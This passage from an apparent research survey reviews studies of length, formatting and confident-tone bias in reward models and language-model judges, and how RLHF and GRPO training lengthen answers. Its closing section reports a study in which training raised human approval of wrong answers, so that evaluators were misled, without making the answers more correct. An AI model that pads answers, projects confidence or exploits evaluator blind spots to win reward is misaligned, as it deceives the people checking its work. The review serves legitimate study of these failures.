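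χⱼ = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L),

where φ is a copy's loss on one group of comparisons, ℓⱼ is its loss on pair j, and L is its average loss on the training data. If the copies that fit pair j unusually well also make fewer Hard errors, the covariance is positive and χⱼ is negative. More weight on that pair should then reduce Hard errors.

The researchers calculated the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should raise the loss on Easy comparisons while lowering it on Normal and especially Hard ones. They then retrained the model with the new weights. About 5% of pairs got a negative weight, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

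| Task | Change in Easy accuracy | Change in Normal accuracy | Change in Hard accuracy | Cue weight before | Cue weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −6.3 points | +0.7 | +2.9 | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Answering harmless requests | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| Chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Maths | −11.4 | −2.2 | +13.7 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

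In chat, this removed the bias almost exactly, with the new model right in 65.5% of Easy comparisons and 65.9% of Hard ones. But discrimination rose only from 0.39 to 0.40. The model stopped using style without getting better at recognising errors, so losses on Easy comparisons offset most of its gains on Hard ones.

On the safety tasks, the correction went too far and left a preference for plainer answers. This did the most damage on harmless requests, because the right answer there is often much longer than the competing refusal. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and the method had reversed more than a quarter of them. When the researchers reset their weights to 1, Easy accuracy on harmless requests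 fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the overall gain on Hard comparisons remained.

A correction learned from all the tasks together can therefore be too strong for one and useless for another. With a separate target for each task, Easy accuracy on harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points, and Hard accuracy rose by 12 points in chat, 23 in maths and 2 in code. But accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. A cruder method, which reweighted pairs only by the difference in length, lowered accuracy by 9.4 points and made the model more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones.

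These gains may be smaller on other data, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2B version and 13.6 in the 27B version, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that different models may learn somewhat different shortcuts from the same preference pairs.

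### Suppressing features and collecting more data

Other methods don't change the reward model's training. SteerRM, described by Wang and colleagues, finds patterns of activity associated with Markdown formatting in a trained reward model and suppresses them as the model scores an answer. Its best result in the main tests was a gain of 10.3 points on Hard comparisons, with a loss of 5.5 points on Easy ones. Normal accuracy fell by 0.2 points, so this method too barely changed the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

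Zhao and colleagues trained their reward model so that its scores would not correlate with the length curve they had fitted. On a set of human preferences, the original model agreed with people 80% of the time when they chose the longer answer and 59% when they chose the shorter one. After this training, the figures were 71% and 67%, and overall agreement fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. As with Bu and colleagues' results, lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, since people chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs.

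The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 took a more expensive route. They selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, using both people and language models, and trained reward models of several sizes. Wang and colleagues reproduce their RM-Bench scores:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 36 points |
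| Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 11 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, with the 40-million-pair set | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4 points |

Here Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are all high, which reweighting never achieved. The best model can tell right answers from wrong ones in nearly every comparison, so few comparisons are close enough for style to decide. Its cue weight also seems smaller, at about 0.2 compared with 0.6 for the smallest model. These estimates are rough because the published scores average over all the tasks, and they have the same problem of units. But the first three models had much the same training data and judged the same answers, so comparing them is fairer than comparing maths with safety. The comparison gives some support to the view that evaluators rely less on style when they can check more.

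### Newer models and the opposite bias

A reward model with a small style gap on RM-Bench may still be sensitive to length. Fein and colleagues included three of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models in their March 2026 study of grade-school maths. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after the researchers corrected for the effect of padding.

| Reward model | Ordinary correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after the correction |
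|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The correction relies on the numbers inside a reward model that represent an answer just before it gets a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these numbers over padded solutions and over ordinary ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. For a new answer with internal numbers h, they subtracted the part that lies along this direction:

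h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The correction removed the older model's length bias, but its accuracy fell to chance, because its 84% accuracy on padded solutions had come from their length. The newer models could already recognise many correct solutions, and the correction restored much of the accuracy they had lost by giving long ones lower scores. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

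The newer models may have penalised padding because they could detect it, or only because they were trained against verbosity. The penalty may also have been justified, since the researchers used a fairly small language model to add the padding and instructed it to make each solution at least two or three times longer.

A confident tone had a more uniform effect. Fein and colleagues compared a plain statement of the correct answer with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure". They separated questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first from those on which it had not. On multiple-choice maths questions, the larger Qwen3 model preferred the confident version 100% of the time in the first group and 99.7% in the second. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the figures were 99.8% and 98.7%. The preference seems not to depend on whether the model ranked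 the correct answer first, although a preference already at 100% cannot increase. On some other questions, it was much weaker when the model had ranked the answers wrongly. Ranking answers wrongly isn't quite the same as being unable to check them, because it makes some sense for a model that mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one to score the hedged version higher.

The study also found that a user's wrong suggestion could sway reward models even on questions they could answer. When the researchers added such a suggestion to questions a model had judged correctly without it, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a single direction could not fix this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

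### Scoring one step at a time

Process reward models, used mostly in maths, score each step of a solution separately, which can make a long solution easier to check. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these models have a length bias too. The researchers lengthened individual steps without changing the reasoning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite the steps in more words, and the longer versions consistently got higher scores. Scoring each step separately therefore does not by itself stop a model from giving higher scores for length alone.

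To correct for this, Zheng and colleagues trained a second network to pick up whatever in a step goes with its length. If r is the original score, g is the second network's output and ℓ is the number of tokens, the corrected score is

r* = (r − c)σ(g) − αℓ,

where σ is the logistic function, and c and α are constants that set the strength of the correction. The last term is an ordinary length penalty. The second network is there to catch wordy phrasing that a token count would miss.

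They tested the correction by having the process reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. With solutions from Llama 3 70B, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 tokens to 313. A length penalty alone reduced the average length to 495 tokens but left accuracy at 44.8%.

If length misleads these reward models more on harder problems, removing the length bias should help more on those problems. When Llama wrote the solutions, the gain was larger on MATH500 (4.4 points) than on GSM-Plus (2.8), a set of easier problems. When two weaker models wrote them, the gains were smaller on MATH500 (0.2 and 1.0 points) than on GSM-Plus (1.9 and 1.2).

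## Language models as judges on questions they can and cannot answer

Researchers can find out which problems a language-model judge can solve by asking it to answer each question before grading. They seldom know this about human voters, and they cannot ask a reward model to answer a question. If judges rely more on length when a question is too hard for them, padding should sway them more on problems they cannot solve.

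### Bias on easy comparisons

Early tests used answers that were easy to compare. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), researchers lengthened 23 answers containing lists by repeating the items in different words, which made the answers no better. All the judges were prone to prefer the longer version, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others. The same judges always rated two identical answers as a tie.

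LLMBar, also from 2023, contains 419 pairs of answers to instructions. In most pairs, one answer does what the instruction asks and the other doesn't but looks more polished. People largely agree on which is right, yet newer judges still make mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 200 pairs. With a simple prompt, accuracy ranged from 67% for Llama 3.3 70B to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 74% to 87% when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, which means many of its earlier mistakes came from not checking answers it was able to check.

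Soumik also paired answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Soumik used the same scoring method for a second set of pairs, which presented the same content with and without Markdown formatting.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for Markdown |
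|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognise when extra length was useful. They preferred a complete answer to one cut to about 40% of its length in 88 to 100% of cases. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance, because with 50 pairs a score of −0.12 means only six more verdicts for the shorter answer. The formatting results are harder to dismiss. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

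*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also found that some judges disliked very long answers while others liked them. An average over several judges could therefore hide a bias that grows in one judge and shrinks in another.

### Hard questions without a length cue

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a much harder test, *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions about academic subjects, reasoning, maths and programming several times, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer. Judges see each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors. GPT-4o scored 57% with the better of two prompts, and the best judge at the time, o3-mini, scored 81%.

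Using one model for both answers keeps their style similar. This avoids a problem that *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found in maths, where judges were more likely to pick the correct answer if the stronger of two models had written it. The paper suggests that stronger models may write more convincingly, but did not test this.

It also makes the average lengths almost equal, at 562 tokens for correct answers and 561 for incorrect ones. The two answers in a pair may still differ in length, but on average length gives almost no clue to which is correct. JudgeBench therefore measures how often judges fail when length neither helps nor systematically misleads them. It doesn't test whether they would rely on length if the wrong answers were twice as long.

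JudgeBench also shows that a model's ability to solve a problem is an imperfect guide to its ability to judge answers to it. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o both solve the problems and judge pairs of answers to them. In programming, it solved 74% of the problems but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly. In maths, it solved 59% and judged 75% correctly. A study that sorted questions by whether the judge could solve them would class many programming questions as easy to check even though the judge couldn't check the answers.

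### Padding the wrong answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, came closer to testing whether padding matters more on harder questions. For each of 2,092 questions about medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge, GPT-4o wrote an answer with one planted error, then expanded it to about twice its length. Seven judges chose between the correct answer and each version of the flawed one.

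Padding changed the verdict on 41% of questions for GPT-4o-mini, 34% for Llama 3.3 70B and 33% for GPT-4o, but only 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Polishing the wording while keeping the length similar changed between 2% and 9% of each judge's verdicts, so general instability in the verdicts doesn't explain most of padding's effect on the first three judges.

GPT-4o was neutral towards length in Soumik's test, so the kind of padding may matter. Soumik's longer answers added only filler, and GPT-4o could call a tie. Here, the padding elaborated on an answer that contained an error, and GPT-4o had to choose. Longer answers may also take more effort to check. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that, on three of six datasets, judges generally became less accurate as outputs grew longer.

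Li, Liu and colleagues also report results for 245 harder questions, on which at least one judge preferred the flawed answer before padding. GPT-4o chose correctly both before and after padding on 62% of all questions but only 20% of the harder ones. Much of this drop results from how the harder questions were selected, because a judge that chose wrongly before padding cannot be right both times.

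A fairer comparison is the share of initially correct verdicts that stayed correct after padding. The figures below are calculated from the published totals and assume that judges saw the correct answer first both times, as they did when the researchers selected the harder questions. The second column gives ranges because the paper doesn't report exactly how many of the harder questions each judge initially got right.

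| Judge | Correct verdicts that survived: questions no judge missed | Correct verdicts that survived: questions at least one judge missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 32–67% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 37–56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 39–44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 81–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 85–91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 86–96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 96–100% |

GPT-4o and Llama lost about a third of their correct verdicts even on questions that no judge had missed, which is good evidence of bias on fairly easy material. Both lost more on the harder questions. The two Gemini models and Claude Haiku showed no clear difference between easier and harder questions, and Claude Sonnet may have been slightly steadier on the harder ones.

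The larger losses could occur even if GPT-4o and Llama gave length no more weight, because a correct answer with a smaller lead is easier to overtake. Applying the probit model to Llama's accuracy before and after padding gives a cue weight of about 1.5 to 1.7 over all the questions and 0.9 to 1.4 on the harder ones. The estimate for the harder questions is probably too low, because the researchers chose them for a judge's error before padding, and some of those errors would have disappeared on a second attempt. Still, the figures do not show that Llama's cue weight rises on the harder questions.

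The experiment also lengthened only the wrong answers. If a judge already prefers the wrong answer, lengthening it can't produce another error. Lengthening the correct answer would show whether extra words could make that judge switch to it. Li, Liu and colleagues lengthened the wrong answers in JudgeBench by about half and released the judges' verdicts, but their paper does not report the results.

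*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes questions that every sampled model failed to answer. For these questions, it pairs a correct answer that has no explanation with a long but incorrect chain of reasoning, so a judge that prefers the incorrect one may be responding to its length or to the presence of an explanation. None of the experiments discussed here sorts questions by whether the judge can solve them and then lengthens both right and wrong answers.

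### Judges that reason first

Letting a judge reason before it decides is another way to improve its checking. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the small model Qwen3 4B with and without a reasoning mode in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used answer pairs from RewardBench and had another model lengthen the rejected answers. Other distractions included telling the judge that 90% of people preferred one answer.

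Without reasoning, the judge's average score was lowest for padding, at 73.9 out of 100, compared with 83.4 to 91.2 for the other distractions. Reasoning raised the padding score to 83.5. But the researchers tested padding on only two of RewardBench's four subsets, and the results there were very different:

| Subset | Padding score without reasoning | Padding score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
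| Difficult chat | 59.5 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning tasks | 88.3 | 95.1 |

For the judge without reasoning, padding was the most harmful distraction on difficult chat and the least harmful on reasoning tasks. This seems to fit the view that evaluators rely more on length and style when answers are harder to check, because the judge's ordinary accuracy was also lower on difficult chat (60%) than on reasoning tasks (77%).

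The scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes them as consistency in one place and accuracy in another. If 59.5 is the judge's accuracy with padding, it is almost the same as its ordinary accuracy on difficult chat, so padding did little harm. If it is consistency, padding changed about two verdicts in five. Reasoning clearly helped this judge, but the experiment cannot show whether the judge recognized errors better or gave less weight to length.

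### Removing the evidence

Researchers can make the same answers harder to check by hiding the evidence, as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* did with questions about images. GPT-4o labelled one answer in each pair as more informative, meaning it offered more explanation, facts or context. The researchers then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the other one.

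Even with the image, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and in only 26% where they did not. In the probit model, this corresponds to a discrimination of 0.21 and a cue weight of 0.84. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have done slightly better than GPT-4o, which agreed with people in 66%. GPT-4o's gap may be overstated because it also supplied the labels, but other judges had large gaps too.

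Removing the image widened the gap by up to 18.6 points. The questions and answers stayed the same, so this is some of the better evidence that judges rely more on informativeness when they cannot check an answer. But the gap would also widen if judges gave informativeness the same weight and only became worse at recognising correct answers. Some extra reliance on informativeness would even be sensible, because the more informative answer was usually the better one.

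Length explains only part of this. The equivalent gap for length was at least about 30 points smaller, and the gap for informativeness was still 26 to 46 points when the two answers had similar lengths. Removing filler from answers would therefore leave much of the problem.

The judges also often gave the correct answer when asked the question directly, but then chose a more informative answer that contradicted it. The researchers had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections and compare the original answers with the result. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26% to 45% on pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer, and from 85% to 90% on the other pairs.

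In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and added an explanation. On average, 14 judges rejected 42% of wrong answers shown alone but only 30% of those with a plain justification. Their rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23% to 13%. The judges' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, but they became more willing to accept answers in general, by about 0.4 units on the probit scale.

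The judges were slightly less willing to accept an answer when it came with generic text that gave it no specific support, so extra words alone did not produce the effect. Persuasive explanations for wrong answers also sometimes misled the judges on easy questions that they could answer correctly on their own.

### When two answers are nearly as good

Position bias, a preference for an answer because it appears first or second, is a useful comparison because order has nothing to do with quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that this bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. As with style, a fixed preference for one position would produce the same pattern, because a small bonus rarely changes the verdict unless the answers are close.

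*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the order of the answers matters mainly in close cases. It studies JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and its probability without writing an explanation. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and JEV had given its original verdict a probability of at least 90% in only three of those.

Style could lead to wrong verdicts from JEV even when its confidence was high. On RM-Bench pairs in which both answers had the same style, JEV's confidence was lower for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen correct verdict 84% of the time. This fell to 76% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The researchers propose sending low-confidence cases to a stronger judge, which would therefore catch many errors caused by answer order but could miss some caused by style.

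Position bias also varies between judges. Soumik found almost none in five judges that compared identical answers and could declare a tie. *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, found little position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary. A study of length should therefore show judges every pair in both orders. Otherwise, position bias could be mistaken for a preference for long answers.

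*AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar length bias in judgments of spoken answers. When people had rated two answers as equally good, every model tested preferred the longer one. The paper argues that this bias mainly affects close comparisons, which made up about a fifth of its data, and so barely changes the overall ranking of systems. The bias could matter more when the systems being ranked give answers of nearly equal quality.

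Measurements of length bias can also be distorted when some pairs are closer calls than others. *JudgeSense* (2026) started with comparisons in which people had preferred the longer answer about 70% of the time, and discarded some so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. In an earlier version, people had agreed unanimously on 16% of pairs in one group and 54% in the other. A judge that was unusually good at close calls would have seemed biased by length even if it ignored length.

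Other cues can become more or less influential when a task has no correct answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer as new and the other as old. Switching the labels moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing. Labels identifying the author as a human or a language model mattered more for creative writing than for factual questions. The judge may have treated a recent date as relevant to facts and a human author as relevant to fiction, so a cue's influence on each task may depend on how the judge interprets it.

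## What training does with the bias

Length bias matters more once developers train a model on an evaluator's scores. A slight preference for longer answers rarely changes the verdict when someone compares two answers. But training repeatedly makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the same preference can lengthen nearly everything the model writes.

### How a slight preference becomes long answers

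RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let λ be the strength of the penalty and π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. The model that does best under this rule gives the answer with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, and the reward model adds b points for each standard deviation of extra length. At the optimum, the average length rises by b/λ standard deviations. Singhal and colleagues set λ to 0.04, so a bonus of 0.1 points would raise the average by 2.5 standard deviations. If answers started at an average of 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 40, they would end at an average of 200. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an evaluator with the same bonus would prefer an answer one standard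 deviation longer only 52.5% of the time. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the growth would be smaller.

Quality also rises in proportion to the reward it earns. Suppose quality and length vary independently, and training can move the model only 2 standard deviations in total. If a standard deviation of quality earns 0.2 points and one of length earns 0.1, quality rises by 1.8 standard deviations and length by 0.9. If the answers are harder to check, so that a standard deviation of quality earns only 0.05 points, quality rises by 0.9 and length by 1.8. Length grows twice as much, although a standard deviation of length still earns 0.1 points. Longer answers after training on hard-to-check tasks would therefore not show that the evaluator's cue weight is higher on those tasks.

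A model can also raise its score by changing the format of an answer, which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Lists to Emojis* is usually easier than improving the content. They found that a reward model needs very little data to learn a preference for a format. After they removed every answer containing a list from its training data, a reward model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time when two answers were otherwise identical. Adding pairs in which the answer with a list won raised this to 71.5% when the added pairs equaled 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they equaled 0.7%. An assistant trained on scores from the biased reward models used more lists and bold text, though it had used plenty of both before that training.

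### Where the reward gains came from

Other researchers had noticed that RLHF made answers longer but mostly dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues were the first to study it in depth. They trained 7-billion-parameter models in the three settings described earlier: WebGPT's long-form questions, Stack's technical questions and RLCD's synthetic conversations.

To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. If training only moves a model towards longer answers, its total reward goes up but the reward within each bin stays the same. They also trained models with no reward model at all, using a score that depends only on length:

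R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|.

The score is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, where L is between 120 and 250 depending on the setting. For another comparison, the researchers sampled eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest. The win rates below are against ordinary answers from the untrained model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF | 100 tokens | 203 | 59 |
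| Average length after RLHF | 230 tokens | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that occurred within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Only 2% of the gain remained when comparing answers of similar length, though that figure is shaky because few answers from before and after training could be matched this way. With a drift penalty three times as strong, which held the average answer to 120 tokens, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

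The win rates are more surprising, because a reward that ignored content did about as well as a model of people's preferences. The judges were language models, which may have a length bias of their own, but this can't be the full explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the models trained on length alone wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method did and still won more often. Training for length can apparently improve answers by accident. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so adding description became the easiest way to write more. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

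The problem began in the reward models. The recorded preferences favoured longer answers only modestly, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models learned little from most of the training pairs. When their predictions were confident, they tended to score the longer answer higher, even when that was wrong.

Balancing the data by length had very different effects across datasets. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had learned hardly anything except length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, and the assistant trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers than it had before training. Those answers beat the ones from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

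Length may account for more of the gain when a reward model cannot recognise quality, but the three settings differ in so many ways that this pattern could easily be a coincidence. WebGPT fits it, with the least accurate reward model and the smallest gain within bins. But the RLCD reward model was the most accurate, at 80%, and length still explained nearly three quarters of its gain. Stack's answers were also close to the length limit before training, which left less to gain from length.

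### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Assistants trained on conversation usually learn from a reward model, while those trained on maths often learn from a verifier, which automatically checks answers against a reference answer. If the assistants trained on conversation write more, the cause could be either the prompts or the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

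In the main comparison, every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without assistant training, and used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from the web in several subjects (mostly science and engineering), chat requests, or a mixture. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which Fein and colleagues had found gives padded maths solutions lower scores. The researchers then measured answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and the 500 demanding prompts in Arena-Hard.

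| Training prompts | Reward | Median length on AlpacaEval | Median length on Arena-Hard | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 668 tokens | 613 tokens | 4% |
| Maths | Verifier | 434–440 | 734 | 30% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 434–440 | 740 | 35% |
| Maths | Reward model | 400 | 698 | 34% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 528 | Not reported | 48% |
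| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 665 | 892 | 54% |
| Chat | Reward model | 729 | 970 | 61% |

With the same reward model, the median answer on AlpacaEval was 400 tokens after training on maths and 729 after training on chat. All the models answered the same test instructions, so the difference must come from their training. The effect of replacing the verifier with the reward model also depended on the training prompts. Answers became slightly shorter after training on maths and about 90 tokens longer after training on web questions. On the maths problems in MATH500, every run had a median between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the starting model's 466.

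It is safer to compare the trained models' answer lengths with one another than with the starting model's. The verifier runs produced much shorter answers than the starting model on AlpacaEval but longer ones on Arena-Hard. About a quarter of the starting model's Arena-Hard answers reached the 4,096-token limit, so its lengths there partly reflect answers that never finished.

The extra length doesn't explain most of the improvement in chat. On Arena-Hard, the chat run had a win rate of 79.4% against GPT-4, compared with 64.2% for maths with a verifier. Adjusting for length and formatting reduced these to 77.0% and 62.8%, so the chat run's lead shrank by only one point. The adjustment lowered the win rates of the three runs that included chat prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points each and did not change their order. AlpacaEval's own length correction lowered the chat run's score by more, 7.6 points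 compared with 0.9 for maths with a verifier. The chat run also solved 79.2% of the MATH500 problems, up from 71.6% before training and almost level with the 79.8% for maths with a verifier.

These scores all depend on language-model judges, and a statistical adjustment cannot fully separate length from content. The chat run also led under a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its lead on Arena-Hard was roughly half as large. Still, the gains on maths problems with known answers are hard to attribute to verbosity.

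The experiment therefore supports only the claim that training on open-ended prompts with this reward model produces longer answers than training on maths with the same model. It doesn't show that the reward model relied more on length because the answers were harder to check. Some open-ended answers are easy to check. One of the chat prompts asks for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong, and a user can look up the prices of the places suggested. Another asks for a worked example of an advanced numerical method, which most people couldn't check. Maths answers may also have been hard for the reward model to check, because it never saw the reference answers. Yin and colleagues did not measure how accurately it judged answers to each kind of prompt.

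The prompts also call for different amounts of writing. Training on competition problems with a single boxed answer may teach a model to finish quickly, and that habit could carry over to AlpacaEval. Training on chat requests may reward explanation because people want it. No run combined chat prompts with another kind of reward, because those prompts had no reference answers. The effect of the prompts is therefore unknown. It would be useful to train on the same chat prompts with two reward models that are equally accurate but have different length biases.

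### Longer answers from a correct reward

Answers can also grow when the reward takes no account of length and is always right. Many reasoning models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. An answer with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The original version of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this creates a length bias. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the short answer receives a penalty of 0.01, but each token of the long one receives only 0.001. Among correct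 answers, the division favours short ones.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. Under both versions, answers grew longer as the model improved, so some of the growth may have been useful reasoning. Under ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after improvement had slowed. The corrected version largely prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without reducing accuracy.

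According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the cause is how GRPO averages and normalises, not verifier rewards themselves. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, and warns that researchers often mistake the extra length for a sign that a model is learning to reason.

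This flaw could easily be mistaken for evaluators relying more on length when answers are harder to check. On hard questions most sampled answers are wrong, and GRPO pushes wrong answers to be longer. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes an implicit push towards longer responses on a hard training set, which lasts until the model solves most of the questions. A researcher who saw answers get longer only on the hard set might blame the evaluator for rewarding length, even though the evaluator was an answer key.

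The size of the effect is less certain. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained with this kind of averaging tended to give longer answers when it was wrong, but wrong answers are often longer for other reasons too. In a small comparison in *R²PO*, 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to grade-school problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as modest in GRPO, because the contributions from right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step, and as more serious in a related algorithm, GSPO. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. For example, if one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38.

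The same problem may have affected the earlier results on RLHF. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO. Singhal and colleagues used PPO and ran their experiments on one of the five, the software library TRL. Some of the growth in length they measured may therefore have come from the training code, although the strong correlation between length and reward would have lengthened answers anyway. Yin and colleagues avoided this flaw by giving every token in a batch equal weight.

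### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues asked people whether they believed the trained model's wrong answers, which none of the experiments above did. They used the reading questions and programming problems described at the start, with the same time limits of three and ten minutes.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one built from Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had typically tested each program on two or three simple inputs. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the evaluators' agreement with one another (0.63).

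| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

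Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' error rate passed 50%. Since about half of the answers were correct, evaluators must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones, which greater generosity alone cannot explain.

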